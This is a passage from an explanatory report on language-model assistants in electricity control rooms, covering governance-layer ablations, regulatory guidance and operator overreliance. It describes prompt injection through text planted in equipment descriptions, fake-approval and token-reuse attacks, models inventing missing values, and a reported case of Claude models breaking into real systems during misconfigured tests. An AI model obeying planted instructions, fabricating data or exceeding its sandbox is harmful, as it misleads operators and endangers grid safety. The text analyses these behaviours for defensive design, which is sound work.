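The group also ran Mistral-Nemo with the same tools but no governance layer, for 354 runs. All 45 runs that required approval executed without it. The evidence supported the numbers in 39.2% of the answers, against 100% with the layer. In all 30 runs about missing data, the model made up values. It completed 29.1% of the tasks, compared with 94.1% for the full system.

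The scoring favors the full system, so that last comparison overstates the benefit. In most of the tasks with invalid requests, missing data, failed services or approvals, a run succeeds only if the layer shows the operator a particular kind of message. A model without the layer cannot produce that message, so it would fail even if it wrote a sensible refusal. These tasks and the attacks account for 168 of the 354 runs. The model alone passed 15 of those 168, and the full system passed 161.

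The figure for approvals also partly results from the design, because without an approval step a tool runs as soon as the model calls it. The 45 runs show that nothing else in the system would have stopped those tools, but not that a model overrode an operator who had said no.

The 186 ordinary runs allow a fairer comparison. The model alone completed 47.3% of them and the full system 92.5%, although they chose the right tool about equally often (95.2% and 96.8%). Almost all of the extra failures came from unsupported numbers. But removing the layer had also removed the summaries, so the model had to find a day's maximum itself in raw output of up to 12,000 characters per result. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes.

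To separate the effects of the summaries from those of the check on the finished answer, the group switched each on and off and did 132 runs of numerical tasks in each combination.

| Summaries | Answer check | Answers withheld | Delivered with supported numbers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 | 132 | 119 |
| Off | On | 60 | 132 | 113 |
| On | Off | none | 131 | 120 |
| Off | Off | none | 123 | 106 |

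With summaries, the model rarely broke the rule against typing numbers. The check withheld two answers, one with an unsupported figure and one with a correct figure that the model had typed itself. Without summaries, the check withheld 60 answers, of which only nine contained unsupported numbers. So the summaries prevent most violations, and the check catches the rest but discards many correct answers in doing so.

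Even with both off, nine of 132 answers had unsupported numbers, compared with 94 of 186 ordinary runs with the whole layer removed. In the ablation, the prompt still included the instruction to cite labels, and the other limits still applied. The 39.2% therefore measures the effect of removing everything at once, so a designer can't attribute it to any single safeguard.

### A router that needs no language model

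In another version, the group kept the layer and replaced the language model with a router, a program that picks a tool by matching words in the request against fixed rules. The four rules held again. The router completed 77.4% of the ordinary runs, compared with 92.5% for the system with Mistral-Nemo.

The language model's whole measured advantage over the router comes from the twelve tasks that need two tools. The router can call only one tool, which explains 36 of its 42 failed runs. In the other six, it confused wind with solar power. On questions that needed a single tool, the router succeeded in 144 of 150 runs (96%), while Mistral-Nemo succeeded in 235 of 250 (94%) in the main test. The two-tool tasks all use the same pair of tools in the same order, so a programmer could add that pair to the router in an afternoon.

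The test probably overstates how well the router would work in practice, though, because its requests are made from templates, which fixed rules handle well. Real operators use abbreviations, leave things out and ask two questions at once. In half of the attack runs, the router gave up because it didn't recognize the request inside the surrounding text. That did no harm there, but it would annoy an operator with a legitimate question. A utility could send requests the router recognizes straight to the right tool, much as Grid-Mind does with capacity questions, and leave the rest to the language model.

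### Eleven answers from the wrong source

Of the 11 wrong selections in the main test, five retrieved the wrong series. In one, the operator asked for the next day's load forecast and got the generation forecast, and in another, the model read the solar column when the question was about wind. Two retrievals started on the neighboring day, and three simulations used the neighboring hour. The last returned the default number of notifications when the operator had asked for three.

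Load and generation are different quantities, as the definition in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) makes clear:

total load = generation + imports − exports − power used for storage

Suppose Greek power plants are forecast to generate 7,000 MW at 20:00 tomorrow, with 1,500 MW exported and none stored. The load will then be 5,500 MW. If the language model retrieves the generation forecast and writes that load will peak at F1, the placeholder for that forecast, the operator reads that load will peak at 7,000 MW, which is 27% too high.

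This confusion matters more when Greece trades more electricity. *Greece achieves record renewables output but also curtailments in 2025* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026) reports net exports of just over 3 terawatt-hours for 2025, an average of about 340 MW. *Greece is the energy feeder of the Balkans* (Tsiliopoulos, 2026) gives 3.374 terawatt-hours for the first quarter of 2026 alone, an average of about 1,560 MW. The same mistake would have caused an error more than four times as large in that quarter as in an average hour of 2025.

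All 11 answers satisfied the fourth rule. The provenance of the 7,000 MW is complete and correct: it is the maximum of the generation forecast, at 20:00, from a named tool call. The layer cannot determine whether the operator wanted that series, because the operator's intention appears only in the wording of the question, which the model has to interpret.

Mylonas and colleagues argue that such mistakes are at least visible, because the Results block names the variable and the time. An operator who reads "day-ahead generation forecast" under an answer about load can spot the problem. They haven't yet tested whether operators do, but plan to in a simulated control room.

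They also plan to give the layer a list of easily confused sources. If a request involves one of them, the layer would ask the operator which series to use before retrieving anything. This should help when the model might confuse load with generation, or wind with solar. It wouldn't help when the question says 14:00 and the model simulates 15:00. Ordinary software could catch that error by reading explicit times out of the question and comparing them with the arguments. A stronger model would also make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

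No language model could correct a simplification in the twin itself. To simulate a given hour, the software divides the country's total load equally among the 20 load points. If the total is 6,000 MW, each point gets 300 MW, whether it represents part of a city or a thinly populated region. If one area actually uses 600 MW, the simulated flow on the lines that serve it could be far too low, and the Results block would still present that flow with its unit, time and source. Mylonas and colleagues test only the layer and the language model, and cite earlier work for the accuracy of the twin's calculations.

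### "The line is secure"

The layer controls the numbers in an answer, but the model writes the words around them. Suppose an operator asks whether line 7 is secure at 14:00. The model can simulate that hour with all lines in service, which needs no approval. The simulation shows line 7 at 82% of its limit and no violations anywhere. The model then writes, "Line 7 is at F1 with F2 violations, so the line is secure."

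The layer fills in the two figures and delivers the sentence. The simulation did not include the N-1 test, and line 7 might reach 120% if a neighboring line failed. The model still followed all four rules, because it used a listed tool, stayed within its allowed steps, needed no approval and wrote no numbers itself.

Many other statements can pass the check in the same way. The model could describe a line at 97% as comfortably below its limit, or say that load is falling when the later of two cited values is higher. The paper describes a check for literal numbers and doesn't say whether it would catch an amount in words, such as "about half its limit". Solatorio warns that users may take a mark on a verified number as a guarantee for the whole answer. They could make the same mistake with a sentence that has two correct figures and a wrong conclusion.

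Software could also supply the conclusion, as it does in Grid-Mind. The Greek twin has 46 lines, so a program could simulate the loss of each one and record the result as another fact, labelled "secure", "not secure" or "not tested". In the example, the language model would have to cite "not tested". The twin also includes a program that predicts from load and generation whether the grid will pass the N-1 test. Mylonas and colleagues trained it on simulations of every line outage. Its predictions would need their own label, because they can be wrong for an hour that nobody has simulated.

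The designer would still have to stop the model from adding its own verdict. The layer could block words such as "secure" and "safe" unless the answer cites a test result, but it would miss phrases such as "you can go ahead". A stricter option is to show only the summary for questions about security, without the model's commentary. This would be easy to build because the system can already produce a plain summary for every tool. Operators would lose the explanation, but that may matter little for a yes-or-no question about a line.

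### Instructions hidden in the data

An attacker can also try to influence a language model by planting text in the data it reads. This attack is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

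Databases once had a similar problem, when text typed into a web form could act as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. David C therefore considers it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds, using safeguards that don't rely on a language model.

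The Greek layer is a safeguard of this kind. One of the 14 attacks plants text in the description of a piece of equipment, which the network tool returns to the model. For example, a transformer's description might end with an order to start a new forecast, and the model might obey and request one. The layer handles this like any other request, and because forecasts need approval, the forecast doesn't run until the operator confirms. If the planted text leads the model to request an unlisted tool, the layer refuses. The layer doesn't have to recognize the attack, which matters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

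In the 70 attack runs of the main test, the model requested unlisted tools 15 times and the layer blocked every request. Attacks that claimed a superior had already given approval, or that tried to reuse an old approval token, also failed. However, only one of the 14 tasks used text planted in a description, and its five runs all used the same text. The layer also flagged the corrupted measurements in the test, but these were either wildly implausible or not numbers at all, so they stood out more than a false reading of a believable size would.

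*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One of the paper's designs is stricter than the Greek system because the model must fix its list of tool calls before it sees any data. The Greek model chooses its next tool after reading each result, so planted text could still steer it from the load series to the generation series. Fixing the list in advance would prevent that, but the model could then no longer follow up on an unexpected result, such as a line being out of service.

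Planted text can also change what the model writes. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an assistant emails the day's calendar to the user's boss, and text hidden in a calendar entry can change the message, though not the recipient. On the grid, a description might contain the claim that line 7 has passed all its security checks, and the model might repeat this to the operator without using a forbidden tool or a typed number. Approval is not a complete defense either, because planted text could produce a prompt that looks routine, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired people approve unsafe actions.

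The same paper describes a remedy that resembles numbered facts. The model that chooses the tools never reads untrusted text. It receives a placeholder, which ordinary software later replaces with the text. In the Greek system, the placeholder T1 could stand for the transformer's description, and the layer would show the description to the operator as a quotation. The model could then pass the description on without reading it, but it could no longer answer questions about its contents.

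## The 2025 joint guidance: who may decide, and whether people catch errors

The Greek system has an operator confirm some of its steps, and most of the other designs also leave the final decision to a person. On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published official advice on this division of work in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA wrote the guidance with the FBI, the AI security center of the National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

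### Where the agencies place language models

The agencies use the Purdue model, which sorts equipment and networks into levels, from sensors at the bottom to business offices at the top. For example, the reading of 240 MW on line 2 starts in an instrument at level 0. It passes through a remote terminal unit (level 1) and SCADA (level 2) to the historian (level 3). A planner in an office who studies last month's flows works at level 4.

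| Level | Contents | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems such as historians | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
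| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, analyzing plant data together with office data |

At levels 0 to 3, the AI is typically a predictive model trained on plant data for one task. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. ELECTRA and OPG's records assistant fit this description. SEA-IT fits less well, because it is meant to help operators respond to alarms as they arrive. But the agencies are describing common practice and don't forbid such a tool. They list recommendations to operators as a possible use of AI at level 3, without specifying the kind of AI.

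### What counts as a safety decision

The agencies are much firmer about decisions. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because AI can invent plausible but false information. They mean physical safety, so the warning covers decisions that could injure people or damage property. Deciding whether a line is dead before a repair crew touches it is clearly a safety decision, while deciding which of two outage requests to study first usually isn't. The dispatcher's question about 14:00 falls in between, because a wrong approval might only raise costs or might overload another line.

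The agencies' stated reason for not letting a model decide is that models hallucinate, and that reason would weaken as models improve. But a false switch reading would mislead even a model that never hallucinated, so there would still be a reason not to let it decide.

The warning is about making decisions, and the agencies set no equally firm limit on advice. But they recognize that advice can be harmful, since in the same entry they list false information reaching decision makers as a cause of unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage.

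### Sending data out without a way back in

The agencies recommend pushing data out of the control network instead of letting an AI system connect to the network to fetch it. A program inside the control network selects the values the assistant needs and sends a copy outside, preferably over a one-way link. On the way, the data can pass through a storage area where the operator audits what leaves. The assistant reads only the copy, so an attacker who takes control of it has no standing connection to the equipment.

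The separation has to be technical. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as planned would have prevented the incidents, although it considers isolation only one of several necessary defenses.

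A utility should therefore test the barrier, for example by trying to connect to the control network from the assistant's machine. A gateway whose hardware can send data in only one direction is harder to misconfigure than a firewall rule.

With one-way export, the assistant can't request a newer reading when the last one is too old. On a strictly one-way link, the sender also gets no confirmation that anything arrived. If the link fails, the copy may keep showing the last values, so it needs regular test messages, as an alarm list does.

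CISA and its partners name network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams among the data that attackers value most. An assistant needs many of the same documents to answer questions, so its copy is also worth stealing. The agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially on servers that outside parties control, which is another reason to run a model locally.

An operator who follows a model's wrong recommendation, for example by opening a breaker, brings the error into the control network, and no gateway prevents this.

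### People, fallback and testing

For AI that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest using the plant's existing change-management process. A proposed outage would then go through the same study and approval whether an engineer or a language model drafted it. The agencies urge more caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. They advise limiting such control unless a person is involved.

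The joint guidance also recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a different sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. An approval button alone helps much less, because it gives the operator nothing to check the output against.

Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies want operators to set performance and safety thresholds that trigger the switch, and to include steps for bypassing a failed AI system in their safety and incident procedures. A threshold for output quality is useful only if someone measures it during operation. A utility that uses an AI assistant could have an engineer recheck a random sample of its answers every week.

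Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, in simple setups that allow quick changes. It should then move to more realistic systems, including some with real control hardware, and only after that to further tests in production. Before any of this, the agencies write, an operator should ask whether an established technology would meet the need. The Greek group's word-matching router, for example, handled single-tool questions about as well as the language model.

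The agencies also want operators to know how many false alarms to expect compared with real ones. Suppose an assistant screens 500 outage requests a night, five of which would overload a line. It flags four of the five, and it wrongly flags 5% of the 495 safe ones, or about 25. Only four of its 29 warnings are then correct (14%), and dispatchers may soon start dismissing them. The other 471 requests appear safe, but one would overload a line, and staff would have to redo all 471 studies to find it.

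### Binding rules in Europe and the United States

The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its duties for high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

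The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary its research service updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

A high-risk system that enters service before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private utility that installs an assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. If the utility replaced the language model, it might have to argue about whether that was a significant change.

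The 2026 amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a company could describe a control-room adviser as user assistance. The adviser's high-risk status would then depend on whether a wrong answer counts as endangering anyone when an operator, not the adviser, controls the equipment.

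The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from its draft guidelines, classifies two very similar grid tools differently. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. An alarm assistant such as SEA-IT could match either description.

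In another example, a tool warns the control center of a coming outage and the operator switches loads to prevent it. The Commission does not consider this tool high-risk, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. But an operator who believes a false warning might shift power onto a line that is already near its limit. The Commission's reasoning holds only if the operator checks the warning before acting.

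Other examples are easier to apply. An AI-based guide to network maintenance for digital infrastructure is not high-risk, which suggests that a European version of ELECTRA wouldn't be either. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk, so a tool can be high-risk even if it only makes predictions.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that for the system to be high-risk, the draft also requires the organization using it to be a "critical entity", which governments designate under a separate EU directive. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at its neighbor. The draft's examples can also be disputed, because the guidelines will not be binding even once final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the European Commission's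 *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), organizations that use high-risk systems have their own oversight duties, which the Commission planned to explain in separate guidelines that year.

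The Commission treats some advisory tools as low-risk because a person checks their output, but Article 14's requirement to make such checking workable covers only high-risk tools. The others are still subject to a more general duty to support staff in learning about AI, but since the July amendment, that duty doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

In the United States, NERC's rules for assessing the grid and the NRC's licensing of reactor operators apply regardless of which software the operator uses. The operator keeps these duties when a language model drafts an answer. Utilities in Chicago and Athens could therefore both use a language model as an adviser today, and in both places the operator would remain responsible for acting on a wrong answer.

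### Deciding and advising

Accountability is one reason to keep the decision with a person. After an accident, investigators can ask a dispatcher why a power line went out of service, and a utility can retrain or replace someone who ignored a procedure. A language model can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer, and the model bears no consequences. CISA and its partners hold people responsible for physical safety regardless of the tools they use.

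Operators also know things that aren't in any database. A dispatcher may have heard on the phone that the crew is running late, or remember that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. The agencies expect operators to add this kind of context and to notice errors in the AI's work. Making decisions also keeps operators in practice for emergencies.

These benefits depend on the operator judging the situation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) divides a decision into observing, orienting and deciding. A recommender system gathers the information and interprets it, and may also propose the decision. Because operators no longer have to form a separate judgment, they can easily rely too much on the suggestion and formally approve a decision that the software mostly made.

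Time pressure makes this more likely. Suppose operators have five minutes to reduce the flow on an overloaded line, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to recommend changing the output of two power plants. The operator could spend the next four minutes checking the measurements and the simulation, but that would leave less time to act. If the assistant has been right in the last 200 cases, most people would think it reasonable to follow the recommendation immediately. They would think the same about trusting all 471 requests that appeared safe, because doing so would be right 99.8% of the time.

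The distinction between advice and decision is therefore much more useful for planning than for emergencies. ELECTRA's page citations let an engineer check a quoted standard in about a minute, and installing the cabinet can wait that long. Approval tokens guarantee that an operator confirmed a particular action, but not that the operator examined it. A utility should assume that operators will usually follow an emergency adviser's advice, and should test the adviser as strictly as software that acts on its own.

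### Experiments with advice that may be wrong

Three experiments come close to this situation, though none had a language model advise a control-room operator. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) has the most similar setting, a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. All participants had production graphs, an alarm list and written procedures on screen. One group also saw suggestions from an AI system, which identified the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded and gave a short version of the procedure. Participants who agreed with a suggestion acknowledged it and then followed the steps.

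Advice that arrives before the alarm gives operators more time, but it is hard to check because the other screens may still look normal. Comparing the two groups can measure whether suggestions help, but an experiment has to include wrong suggestions to measure whether people catch errors.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) did this for emergency medicine. Each participant worked through 12 short cases. Three had no AI support, three had information the AI had put together, and six had that information plus two recommendations each, one on blood transfusion and one on neurosurgery. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. They made nine of the 12 recommendations correct and put the three wrong ones in borderline cases, where an error would look realistic.

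The researchers needed enough errors to study overreliance, but not so many that participants stopped trusting the system. One error in four is still far more than a utility would accept. If an assistant were wrong once in 100 answers, a participant who saw 12 answers would have only an 11% chance of seeing an error (1 − 0.99¹²). Experiments therefore have to use unrealistically poor advice, and participants who notice several mistakes will probably check more carefully than operators who haven't seen one for months.

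The clearest numbers come from *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), which studied pilots choosing where to land. In one scenario, the airport at Hanover was running out of capacity, and air traffic control would have said so to any pilot who considered the traffic there. The researchers counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. Pilots who saw AI recommendations did this six times as often as pilots without AI.

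The published statistics are consistent with two groups of eight pilots, where six of those who saw recommendations were overreliant, compared with one of those without AI. Groups that small leave the size of the effect very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' overreliance rates runs from 0.92, which would mean no increase, to 39. The researchers' one-sided test gave a probability of 0.02 for a difference at least this large arising by chance. A two-sided test on the same counts gives 0.04, still below the usual limit of 0.05.

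The only pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic were among the three who ignored the recommendations. This fits the idea that a recommendation can stop people from looking for missing information, even when they are trained to look for it. On a grid, the assistant might fail to mention that a second line is out for repair, and a dispatcher who would normally ask about it might not.

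A utility could run a similar test in its own training simulator before it adopts an assistant. Some operators would work without the assistant, some would see only the evidence it retrieved, and some would also see its recommendation. The wrong advice used in the test should include more than invented figures, which may be the easiest errors to notice. It could also apply a night rating on a hot afternoon, rely on a switch that falsely shows as closed, or omit an N-1 test. Operators would need a different check to catch each of these errors.

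Such a test needs more people than the pilot study had. If 20% of operators missed an error without an assistant and 40% missed it with one, a study would need about 80 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few control rooms employ that many. Utilities could pool their results or give each operator many scenarios, although repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from different people.

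### Losing the skill to work without the assistant

Overreliance can also build up over years. CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misread its output or be unable to fix it. Losing those skills would undermine the agencies' own safeguard, since a plant can return to manual operation only if someone there still knows how.

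Exelon's engineers illustrate how this could happen. Looking up a requirement by hand is slow, but it also teaches them how the standards fit together. An engineer who has only ever used ELECTRA saves that time but may never learn which book to open, and would be less likely to notice when a quotation comes from the wrong one. This loss has to be weighed against the benefit of correcting outdated knowledge, as Gas GPT did at BGE.

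The agencies recommend training that keeps up staff's operating skills while they use the AI, and clear written procedures for working with it. They don't estimate how quickly skills fade, and the rate probably differs between looking up a clearance and stabilizing a grid. A utility can measure it by switching the assistant off for a few simulator sessions each year and recording how long staff take and how many mistakes they make. It would need to record the same figures before introducing the assistant, because afterwards there may be nobody left who works without it.
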